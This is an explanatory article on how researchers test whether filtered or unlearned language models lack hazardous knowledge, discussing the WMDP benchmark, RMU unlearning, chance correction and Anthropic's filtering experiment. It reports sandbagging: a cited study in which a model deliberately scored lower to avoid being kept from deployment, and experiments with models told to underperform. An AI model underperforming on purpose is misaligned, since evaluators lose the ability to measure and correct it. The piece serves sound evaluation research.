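# Measuring absent knowledge in filtered language models with proxy hazard benchmarks

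## What it means for a language model to lack knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, and it also learns much of what they contain. Some of that could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some developers therefore remove hazardous information from the collection before training, then try to show that the finished model lacks it.

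Researchers cannot publish a test of real weapons knowledge, so they use a proxy benchmark, which tests safer knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. The usual choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that lacks the hazardous knowledge should do badly on it. But models also do badly on tests for several other reasons, so a low score is weak evidence that the knowledge is absent until researchers rule those out.

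### Putting knowledge in and keeping it out

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the weights encode many facts, but in a form that people can't read directly.

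Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text to suit it to a task or style. In refusal training, which is one use of fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of harmful requests being politely refused. The model learns to decline such requests, but nothing in the procedure makes it lose the facts needed to answer them.

Unlearning, a more ambitious approach, changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses the training step on the unwanted text, which makes that text less probable. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes between methods meant to remove knowledge and methods meant only to keep it out of the model's output. The second kind may act on the prompt, the model's internal state or its final probabilities.

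In pretraining data filtering, the developer searches the training documents for a chosen subject with keyword lists or an automatic classifier, deletes the matches, and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. This produces a filtered model. Filters miss some relevant documents and delete some harmless ones that use the same vocabulary.

### Why a model might score low

When a model scores low on a hazard benchmark, its developer hopes the knowledge is absent, meaning that the model never learned the facts and its weights do not encode them. The most troubling alternative is suppressed knowledge, which the weights still encode although the model's answers do not show it.

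Suppression is possible because a model can hold information internally that does not appear in its output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats a model as two parts, a backbone that turns text into internal representations and a decoder that turns those representations into words. An unlearning method can make the decoder insensitive to a fact, so that almost no information about the fact reaches the output. The amount of information in the representations depends only on the backbone, and it stays above zero whatever happens to the decoder. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places weakened knowledge, which an attacker may partly recover, between suppression and true forgetting.

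The distinction matters in practice because suppressed knowledge can come back. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless text, whereas a model retrained without that content ideally would not. Relearning tests use this difference by measuring how quickly a model gains the target knowledge during fine-tuning.

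An unfamiliar question format can also lower a model's score. A biology filter may remove exam papers, which leaves the filtered model with less practice at multiple-choice questions than the unfiltered one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents that had passed the paper's keyword filter. Both models gained about two percentage points on a biology subset of WMDP, and the filtered one still scored far lower, so lack of practice with the format explains very little of the gap.

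Refusal training may make a model decline questions it could otherwise answer correctly, and a scorer who counts every non-answer as wrong will record ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction fine-tuning, the stage that usually introduces refusals, so this problem hardly affects their filtered models, but it affects commercial chatbots much more.

Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model whose goal was to advance mathematics learned that scoring above 50% would stop its deployment. It scored lower than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to do worse.

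Clinicians have long used forced-choice tests to detect faked memory problems. A person who knows nothing should score near chance, so a person who scores far below it has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this test to three small language models, using ten-option questions (chance is 10%) in four subjects. When told to underperform, the models did not score significantly below chance in any of the twelve combinations of model and subject. One model did comply, but it did so by favouring options E and F regardless of the right answer's position. When told to pick the least likely answer, two of the three models scored well below chance in most subjects, and one of them scored 2.4% in economics. A score far below chance is therefore good evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score near chance does not rule out sandbagging.

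### Absence as a comparison

Since nobody can inspect the weights and confirm that a fact is missing, researchers usually define absence by a counterfactual. Let $D$ be the full training data, $S$ the part of $D$ that deals with the subject, and $A$ the training procedure. A model lacks knowledge of the subject if it behaves like $A(D \setminus S)$, a model trained in the same way on everything except $S$. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define successful unlearning by this standard in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, and they insist that $S$ must contain every example of the subject. They use "untraining" for the different and easier task of removing the influence of a few chosen examples.

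A model that lacks knowledge of a subject under this definition may still answer questions about it correctly, and so score above chance, because it can generalise from the rest of its training data. For example, a model whose training data contained nothing about oboes could probably infer that an oboe has a vibrating reed, given enough text about bassoons.

A filtered model automatically meets the definition only if the filter caught all of $S$. If the filter missed five percent of the documents in $S$, the developer has trained a model on $D$ minus most of $S$, and how much the model learned from the missed documents has to be measured. Triantafillou and colleagues also concede that no sensible $S$ exists for some abilities, such as edge detection, which a model may learn from many kinds of training examples. Many of a chemist's skills, such as arithmetic, reading a protocol and spotting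 a contradiction, are probably similar, and a filter aimed at hazardous chemistry will leave them in place.

The counterfactual defines what real absence looks like, but to show that a particular filter removed knowledge, the developer also needs an unfiltered baseline, a model trained in the same way on the full data. A filtered model might score 27% on a four-option test, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. A very small model could get the same score even after training on every textbook on the subject. If the baseline scores 28%, the filter has removed nothing that the test can detect. If the baseline scores 70%, the filter is the obvious explanation for the 43-point gap.

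The filtered and unfiltered models must be closely matched. O'Brien and colleagues gave theirs the same architecture, with 6.9 billion weights, and the same 550 billion training tokens. Because filtering shrinks the data, the filtered models repeated some of it to reach that total. The team also kept training until the models could reach 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so that the baseline's score was high enough for a drop to be visible. Matching the models rules out several other explanations for a difference in scores, since any general tendency to refuse or sandbag should appear in both. The two should also score alike on subjects the filter was not meant to remove. If they don't, the filter may have produced a worse model overall.

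Even then, a small gap may be noise. Random guessing on 1,000 four-option questions scores within about 2.7 points of 25% in 95% of attempts. With only 100 questions, that margin grows to about 8.5 points. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing scores.

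### Correcting a score for guesses

Take a harmless case. A model answers 200 four-option questions on the history of railways and gets 80 right, or 40%. Some of those 80 will be luck. Suppose that the model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and picks blindly among the four options for the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.40 gives $k = (0.40 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20$. The model knows 40 answers and guesses the other 160, getting a quarter of those, or 40, right. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, use the same formula, with five options, to simulate medical examinations.

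Correcting for chance also makes it fairer to compare two models. If the unfiltered baseline scores 70% on the railway test, it is 45 points above chance, and a filtered model that scores 40% is 15 points above. The filtered model has therefore kept 15/45, or a third, of the baseline's margin over chance. Dividing the raw scores would give 57%, which makes the removal look much less thorough than it was.

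All of this assumes that the model guesses blindly, but guesses are often informed. Pink and colleagues state that their model leaves out partial knowledge and the elimination of wrong options. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of exam scoring methods, expect informed guessing in most cases. If the railway model can rule out one option on every question it does not know, it will guess right on a third of those questions and score 40% while knowing only 10% of the answers ($0.10 + 0.90/3 = 0.40$). Plain accuracy cannot distinguish this case from blind guessing. As *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) points out, it gives full marks for lucky guesses and no credit for partial knowledge.

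Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much elimination contributes to multiple-choice scores. They took several questions about the same passage, pooled all the answer options into one list and had models match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, while one that relied on discarding the three implausible options next to it should do worse. Eltahir and colleagues call this drop elimination credit. On one reading-comprehension benchmark it was 3 points for the strongest model and 24 for the weakest. A filtered model is by design weak on its target subject, so its score there may well include a lot of elimination credit.

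Other habits spoil the assumption too. Models favour certain option positions, and Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, warn of shortcuts that let a model beat chance from the options alone. Suppose that such clues are worth 35% on the railway test to a model that knows nothing about railways. The filtered model at 40% has then kept 5 of the baseline's 35 real points, a seventh instead of a third. (Whether partial knowledge ought to count as kept is another matter. Ruling out an option can take real understanding of the subject.)

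### Loss on held-out text

There is a second kind of measurement that needs no questions at all. The tester takes text on the subject that was in nobody's training data, runs it through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

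where $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of the text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Treat "Canberra" as a single token: a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of Australia is" incurs a loss of about 0.1 nats there, and a model that gives it 0.05 incurs about 3. Lower loss means that the text surprised the model less.

Measuring loss avoids two problems with multiple-choice tests, where a model can eliminate options or favour certain answer letters. But loss has no chance level, so a loss figure means nothing without reference models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use the unfiltered model as the reference for having the knowledge. They measure how much fine-tuning on medical papers a model needs before its loss on unseen papers falls to the unfiltered model's. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model retrained without the Harry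 Potter books as the reference for lacking the knowledge. It compares this with a model that keeps what it learned from the books in a component its developers can switch off. With the component off, the model's loss matched the retrained model's.

An unlearned model should match the reference on new phrasings of a fact as well as familiar ones. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts, applied unlearning methods and compared the results with reference models trained the same way without those facts. Many of the unlearned models looked adequate on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases, however, their loss was on average 2.82 nats below the reference level, which corresponds to roughly seventeen times the probability and shows that they retained the knowledge. Gradient ascent and a related method tended to push the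 loss far above the reference level, which is a sign of damage because a model that had never been taught the facts would be at that level.

The reference also varies between retraining runs. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the loss on individual facts changed by up to 0.93 nats for nine in ten facts. Loss is also averaged over every token, and most tokens carry grammar and style. A filtered model may do badly on medical papers partly because its training data contained little of their jargon, so a gap in loss is better evidence that the model had little exposure to a subject than that it lacks any particular fact about it.

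### What a score has to stand for

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. In a well-known mathematics benchmark, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. About 53% of the papers they reviewed gave some evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

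Claims about filtered models tend to go well beyond what the metric measures. A developer measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions and would like to conclude that a model is safe to release. To reach that conclusion, the developer has to reason from the score to knowledge of the tested facts, from those facts to knowledge of the domain, from knowledge of the domain to the ability to carry out a hazardous task, and from that ability to real-world danger.

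A benchmark score can misrepresent whether a model knows the tested facts because of guessing, question format or suppressed knowledge. Inferring how well the model knows the whole subject is also uncertain, because the benchmark samples it with only a few hundred questions, and a filter built around the benchmark's topics could remove those topics but miss related ones. It is harder still to infer from domain knowledge whether a model can carry out a hazardous task. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP's biology questions measure factual knowledge, and that carrying out harmful work may take other abilities, such as using tools. A model that lacks the knowledge may also still be able to do the task if somebody else supplies the facts.

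Danger depends on the user as much as on the model. A user who can find a fact by searching the web gains little from a model that has memorised it, and a user without materials or laboratory skill may gain little from either source.

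## How the WMDP benchmark was built and what its questions test

In early 2024, governments and AI companies were developing tests for weapons knowledge but kept them private, so outside researchers could not use them to check whether a safety method worked. The tests also covered only a few specific ways of misusing a model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to fill the gap with a test that anyone could download. They meant it to measure what a model knows and to serve as a target for unlearning methods.

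### Writing and reviewing the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI convened a consortium of over twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies to build the benchmark, according to the center's announcement page, *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants in the three subjects wrote the questions. The reported cost was over US$200,000, or at least $54 per question in the final set.

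| Subject | Questions | Share of total | How far guessing strays from 25% (95% of attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 35% | 2.4 points |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% | 1.9 points |
| Chemistry | 408 | 11% | 4.2 points |

Li and colleagues report the subjects separately, which makes sense because an average over all the questions would mostly reflect cybersecurity. The chemistry set is small enough that a model could know a few percent of the answers and still have a score that is hard to distinguish from guessing.

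The writers worked from threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker would proceed and where a language model could help. The chemistry questions cover the stages of an attack, from obtaining materials through synthesis, purification and covert transport to deployment. The cybersecurity questions cover an intrusion from preparation through the break-in to the intruder's attempts to keep control unnoticed.

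Li and colleagues argue that knowledge matters for biological attacks even if materials and equipment hold attackers back more than ignorance does. They say that laboratory automation, outsourcing and community labs may weaken those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around them. They add that knowing about more dangerous threats raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain.

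Before publication, the team immediately dropped any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Biology and chemistry caused most of the concern, so two more specialists checked each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then assessed whether the questions complied with US export controls.

The center's announcement gives a total of 4,157 questions, while the published paper gives 3,668. The project's README, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, explains the difference. On 23 April 2024 the team fixed formatting errors and removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long for convenient automated testing. With help from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, it also removed some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse. The README gives no breakdown of the 489 removed questions.

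Scores from before and after that revision are not strictly comparable. The unmodified open model Yi-34B scored 45.8% in cybersecurity in Li and colleagues' earlier results and 49.7% in their later ones, and the change of question set is the most likely reason.

### Nearby knowledge as a stand-in

WMDP's questions cover information that, according to the Center for AI Safety, "correlates with, is neighboring to, or is a component of actual hazardous knowledge". The center sorts knowledge into three coloured levels: green for general knowledge worth keeping, yellow for the proxy knowledge in WMDP, and red for the hazardous knowledge itself. Testers measure a model's yellow knowledge to estimate its red knowledge. Unlearning is meant to remove red knowledge by removing yellow knowledge, while leaving green knowledge intact.

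The inference is strongest for components, because a model that lacks a fact required for a task cannot do the task unaided. For knowledge that is only related, the inference holds only if the yellow and red levels rise and fall together.

In ordinary models, proxy knowledge and hazardous knowledge probably increase together, because both come from the same journals and textbooks. But filtering changes the training data and unlearning changes the weights, and either can break that correlation. For example, a quiz on sourdough is probably a fair guide to what ordinary models know about brewing. Deleting every document about sourdough from the training data would make the quiz score collapse but leave knowledge of brewing about the same.

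Li and colleagues tested the assumption with 122 biology questions that their reviewers had removed as sensitive. They ran Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on these private questions and on the public biology set, before and after unlearning. Accuracy on the two sets was similar both times, so they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

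This is the right sort of test because it checks the correlation both before and after an intervention, but it is small. It covers one model, one unlearning method and one subject, and with 122 questions each score has a margin of error of about eight points. The private questions came from the same writing project as the public ones, and the documents used for unlearning were the papers behind the biology questions. Unlearning may therefore have removed the source material for both sets, which would lower both scores whether or not the proxy argument holds more widely. The test also compares one set of multiple-choice questions with another, so it cannot show that either set tracks the ability to do harm.

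### RMU and the documents for unlearning

An unlearning method needs examples of what to forget. For biology, Li and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and gathered the papers that the question writers had used. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-hosting site GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate each passage for technical detail about cyberattacks, and kept only the highest-rated passages. They did not attempt unlearning in chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

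With these documents they developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation. RMU fine-tunes three layers so that activations on hazardous text become large and meaningless, while activations on harmless text (Wikipedia articles, in this case) stay as they were. If $h$ is the original model's activation and $h'$ the changed model's, training minimises the average over tokens of

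$$\lVert h'(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h'(x_{\text{retain}}) - h(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far the activations move along it, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects harmless text. In biology, Zephyr-7B fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, Yi-34B from 75.3% to 30.7% and Mixtral-8x7B from 74.8% to 34.0%. Cybersecurity scores, which had been between 44% and 52%, fell to between 28% and 31%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the three models lost two points or less.

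In its announcement, which describes an earlier version of the method called CUT, the center reported that WMDP scores fell to random chance after unlearning. Zephyr-7B scored at chance in cybersecurity (24.9%) but slightly above it in biology (29.3%). RMU's biology scores are also well above the range that guessing would produce. The three models kept between 11% and 18% of their original margin above chance. Some of the remaining margin may come from questions that a model can guess from the wording of the options, a weakness O'Brien and colleagues later examined.

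Li and colleagues also tested whether the model might hold knowledge without showing it. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to read the right answers off the model's activations, using half of the questions for training and half for testing. The probe did only slightly better than chance, and they took this as a sign that RMU had done more than hide the information. But elsewhere they write that, because the method changes so few layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and when they fine-tuned a model that had undergone CUT, its cybersecurity score recovered.

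The methods also removed too much. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, and RMU caused large drops in virology and computer security.

Researchers still use the document collection. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) takes it as the material to forget and Wikipedia text as the material to keep, and reports that its method scores lower than RMU on WMDP with two different models. This set-up creates a measurement problem. Li and colleagues kept the benchmark's questions out of the unlearning process so that methods would have to generalise from related text, but in biology the related text is the same set of papers that the questions came from. A method that removed only the content of those papers would get an excellent score, even if the model still knew the rest of the field.

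### How well the questions represent the subject

Bean and colleagues drew their criteria for a good benchmark from a review of 445 benchmarks. To select these, they filtered 46,114 conference papers by keyword and automatic screening, then had 29 specialists read those that remained. Almost all the benchmarks had a weakness in their definitions, tasks, metrics or claims. The specialists' judgements were only moderately consistent. On 46 papers that two of them read, agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The review ends with eight recommendations, several of which apply directly to WMDP.

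A benchmark should define the phenomenon it measures. About 78% of the benchmarks reviewed did so, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. WMDP's definition is better than many because its threat models describe what the knowledge would be used for. Which knowledge counts as dangerous is still a matter of opinion. The WMDP team paid specialists to write biology questions about dangerous knowledge, then had to delete some of them after publication because the content was not dangerous enough.

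Bean and colleagues also want the questions to be a representative sample. They distinguish targeted sampling, in which the designers map out a subject and choose items across it, from convenience sampling, in which they take whatever is easily available. Just over half of the benchmarks used at least some targeted sampling, and 27% used some convenience sampling. WMDP has elements of both. The threat models guided the choice of topics, but many biology questions came from papers that were free to read.

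The safety review then removed the most sensitive items, so WMDP has the fewest questions on the most dangerous knowledge. This was unavoidable in a public test, but it means a filter could miss some of the worst material without the failure showing up in WMDP scores.

Another recommendation is to measure only the phenomenon of interest. Li and colleagues admit that a model that has memorised key facts may do as well on a question as one that understands the underlying biology. They expect memorised facts to be over-represented, since the open-access papers behind the questions were probably in the models' training data. This could exaggerate the effect of a filter. Deleting the source papers removes the sentences that contain the answers, so the score may drop a long way even if the model still understands most of the subject from other training data.

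WMDP measures practical skill even less well. Its four-option questions are very different from complete real-world tasks, which fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used. Li and colleagues point out that WMDP does not test whether a model would offer the relevant fact in a useful form when somebody planning an attack needed it.

Statistical checks can also help show what a benchmark measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends two that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A bathroom scale that gave tall people high readings whatever they weighed would fail the second check.

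Li and colleagues' earlier results allow a rough version of this for biology:

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU college biology | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 65.3% | 52.4% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 88.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 93.9% | 58.2% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 64.6% | 22.9% |

Unlearning with CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score by more than half but barely changed its college biology score, so the two tests must depend on at least partly different knowledge. The scores of the three unmodified models alone don't establish this, because the models rank in the same order on every test, and three is a very small sample. Zephyr-7B's virology score also fell, either because CUT removed ordinary virology knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge, as Li and colleagues think, or because the WMDP questions test virology to a considerable extent. These scores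 are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Public questions and contamination

The WMDP questions have been public since March 2024, so they can end up in the training data of the models they are meant to test. A model contaminated in this way can recall answers it has already seen, which makes its score a weaker measure of its knowledge of the subject. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers test for contamination, keep some questions private, and check whether the source material is in common training datasets. The WMDP team keeps some questions private because they are sensitive, so it cannot share them as a second test set.

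Deleting exact copies of the questions from the training data can leave behind other text that points a model to the right answer. The examples listed in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) include paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and text generated by other models.

Developers can miss benchmark questions in their own training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the training data for its model, Soofi S, contained paraphrased questions in both languages from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. The team had tracked benchmark scores throughout the relevant stage of training and seen nothing odd. It learned of the problem when outsiders inspected the published dataset.

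Contamination can distort the result of a filtering experiment in either direction. If the full training data contains copies of WMDP questions and the filter removes them along with everything else on the subject, the unfiltered baseline will have memorised answers that the filtered model never saw. The gap between their scores will then overstate how much real knowledge the filter removed. If the filter misses the copies, the filtered model will seem to know more than it does. The first error is more worrying because it makes the filter look better than it is, which gives the developer little reason to look for the error.

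Li and colleagues suggest writing new questions from papers published after a model's training data ends, which would address the problem of memorised answers. It would also complicate a test of absent knowledge, because the unfiltered baseline would not have been trained on those papers either. Any remaining gap between the baseline and the filtered model would reflect general understanding of the field more than knowledge of particular facts.

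A benchmark can be contaminated in a looser sense even if its questions never leak. Bean and colleagues explain that when many researchers try to improve their scores on one benchmark, the methods that keep being used are those that suit it. Unlearning research is vulnerable to this because a new method usually has to beat RMU on WMDP to be seen as progress.

### How current models score

GPT-4, the strongest model Li and colleagues tested when WMDP came out, scored 81.6% in biology, 59.7% in chemistry and 51.8% in cybersecurity on the original question set. Two years later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported scores of 91%, 90% and 91% in the same subjects. It also lists human baselines of 61% in biology and 43% in chemistry, though xAI cautions that these probably underestimate specialists with experience in a question's specific area.

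A test with scores around 90% is nearly saturated, so it is less useful for distinguishing strong models. Grok 4.20 scored four points higher than its predecessor, Grok 4, on WMDP biology but one point lower on a harder virology test, so a higher WMDP score no longer reliably indicates more skill. Li and colleagues had proposed that models scoring above some threshold could be evaluated more fully, for instance by biosecurity experts. xAI describes Grok 4.20's results on biology and chemistry tests as broadly similar to those of other leading models, so any sensible threshold would now select all of them. The benchmark is still in use, though, and xAI's later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists it alongside open-ended and more practical biology tests.

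Saturation matters less for filtering experiments, which depend on the lower end of the scale. A baseline of 91% can fall 66 points before it reaches chance, which leaves plenty of room to measure a filter's effect. Low scores are hard to interpret, however, and Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

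## Anthropic's filtering experiment and its later decision against relying on filtering

In August 2025, Anthropic published a filtering experiment scored on WMDP. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the training data. It reports a 33% relative reduction in harmful capability and no significant loss elsewhere. An Anthropic employee later said the company had not adopted filtering against chemical and biological misuse, partly because narrow filtering had little effect. Both accounts could describe the same sort of result, because the 33% is a third of a very small margin.

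### The experiment

The team used a classifier to score every training document for harmfulness and removed those that scored above a threshold. It then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. To keep the number of documents equal, the team built the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool. The filtered model therefore trained on some replacement documents that the baseline never saw, and any difference between the two models includes the effect of those replacements.

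Chen and colleagues used WMDP to test hazardous knowledge. To test harmless abilities, they used MMLU, a separate test of only its chemistry and biology questions, a mathematics test, and samples of prose and code. They scored prose and code by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. They scored multiple-choice tests by a chance-corrected score, which is the filtered model's margin over chance divided by the baseline's.

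At the threshold the team highlights, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an error of ±0.4 points. The size of that change depends heavily on how one expresses it:

| Measure | Unfiltered baseline | Filtered model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 points, or 9% of the baseline's accuracy |
| Margin over chance | 8.7 points | 5.8 points | 33% of the baseline's margin |
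| Answers known, if all other answers are blind guesses | 11.6% | 7.7% | 3.9 points |

The 33% figure is correct, but two thirds of the margin remained after filtering, and a reader who sees only that figure could easily imagine a much larger change.

### What the error bars cover

Chen and colleagues do not define the ±0.4. If it is a standard error, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 1.8 to 4.0 points, and the relative reduction is between 22% and 44%. If it is a 95% interval, the drop is between about 2.3 and 3.5 points, and the relative reduction is between 28% and 39%. Both intervals for the drop exclude zero, so the filtered model really did score lower on these questions.

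The ±0.4 error is too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, though. WMDP's biology and chemistry sets, the two that fall under CBRN, have 1,681 questions in total. A model that answers each of them once and gets 33.7% right has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and on the full benchmark it would still be 0.8. The ±0.4 probably comes from repeated testing, for instance with different worked examples in the prompt. Repeated testing measures how stable a score is on one set of questions, but not how well the model would do on another set.

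A gap of 2.9 points on 1,681 questions is about 49 questions. If the two models' errors were independent, equally knowledgeable models would show a gap that large about 7% of the time. Both models presumably answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more reliable, but how much more depends on their question-by-question results.

The team also tried several thresholds and reported the headline figure for one of them. If they chose that threshold because it showed a favourable trade-off, a repeat of the experiment would probably show a slightly smaller effect.

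### A baseline close to chance

A baseline of 33.7% is only 8.7 points above chance, which leaves little room to measure a drop. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training until their models could reach 50% on the biology questions. Anthropic's experiment can show that a filter removed some of what a weak model had learned. It is much less informative about a strong model, which may have learned the same facts from many more documents or be better at inferring what is missing. Chen and colleagues describe their models only as medium-sized.

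The remaining 5.8 points are also hard to interpret. The classifier may have missed relevant documents, or ordinary science may be enough to answer many of the questions. Some of the margin may also come from clues in the answer options. If such clues added 3 points to both models' scores, knowledge would account for 5.7 points of the baseline's margin and 2.8 points of the filtered model's, so the filter would have removed about half of that knowledge. The 33% figure could therefore understate how much the filter removed, as well as overstate it.

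Filtering caused no significant drop on any test of harmless capabilities at the chosen threshold, although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. But these tests have a similar weakness. A model that does so badly on WMDP probably has little advanced knowledge of biology or chemistry to lose, so the results might not show whether filtering would damage a stronger model's scientific knowledge.

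### The classifier that looked best

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of detecting CBRN text. The simplest searched for names from a list of hazardous substances and similar terms. The one that used the most compute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, a written definition of harmful content and asked it to judge each document.

To compare these methods they needed labelled documents, and since none existed, they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful documents. The ordinary version answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless ones. The team then calculated each classifier's F1 score,

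$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where precision $P$ is the share of flagged documents that are harmful and recall $R$ is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A classifier that flags half the harmful documents and nothing else has perfect precision but an F1 score of only 0.67.

The prompted Sonnet classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by a much smaller fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Sonnet over all the training data would have cost too much, so the small model scanned everything, and one version of the filter used Sonnet as a second step. That version slightly raised the WMDP score. The small classifier alone lowered it, and the team chose that version. Adding the list of names did not consistently improve the results.

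Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, so a good score on synthetic documents may not carry over to real ones. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn to tell harmful text from harmless text using labelled examples. The first explanation is persuasive because every synthetic document was a language model's answer to an exam question, and very little text on the internet resembles that.

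A simpler cause may be that the second step re-examined only the documents the small model had flagged, so it could only restore documents to the training data. Sonnet may have correctly judged many of them harmless by its definition, even though they covered the neighbouring science that WMDP tests.

The slight increase is still odd, since removing documents about weapons should not teach a model about weapons. Either the replacement documents helped, or scores vary between training runs. If they vary, chance could also explain some of the 2.9-point drop.

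The team also read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched the material it wanted to remove. This check can catch harmless documents that the filter flagged by mistake, but not the harmful documents it missed, which matter more for a claim of absent knowledge. The synthetic documents have another drawback, because WMDP was used both to select the filter and to evaluate it.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost performance. They leave that to future work, along with measuring how much an attacker could recover by putting information in the prompt. Because the baseline was so weak, fine-tuning would have had only 2.9 points to recover.

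### Filtering and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, three months before it published the experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the filtering of training data in one general sentence, which mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. Classification could mean screening for weapons content or only for spam. The card's chapter on dangerous capabilities does not mention a CBRN filter.

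One participant in a later online discussion wrote that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material from Opus 4's data, hoping to keep the model below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards. The card describes the training data too generally to confirm or refute this. Any such filtering was not enough for Anthropic to rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make CBRN weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

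The card does not list WMDP among the biological tests for that decision. Those tests include one in which biosecurity specialists interviewed the model and a trial in which people drafted a weapons acquisition plan with or without its help. In tests of knowledge, Anthropic gave the model search and research tools. Filtering the training data would do little to lower the model's scores on those tests if it could find the missing facts online.

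Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the measures the company relied on to prevent misuse of Opus 4, and pretraining filtering is not one of them. The main measure is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that monitor prompts and responses and block a narrow range of harmful information without removing that knowledge from the main model's weights.

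Anthropic also ran these classifiers on WMDP. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), they blocked 64.6% of the prompts or the model's responses to them, compared with 100% for material from an internal biology trial. Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to block all of WMDP, because the benchmark leaves out questions directly related to the company's threat model. For the same reason, a training filter that deletes only the most dangerous text may barely lower WMDP scores even if it works.

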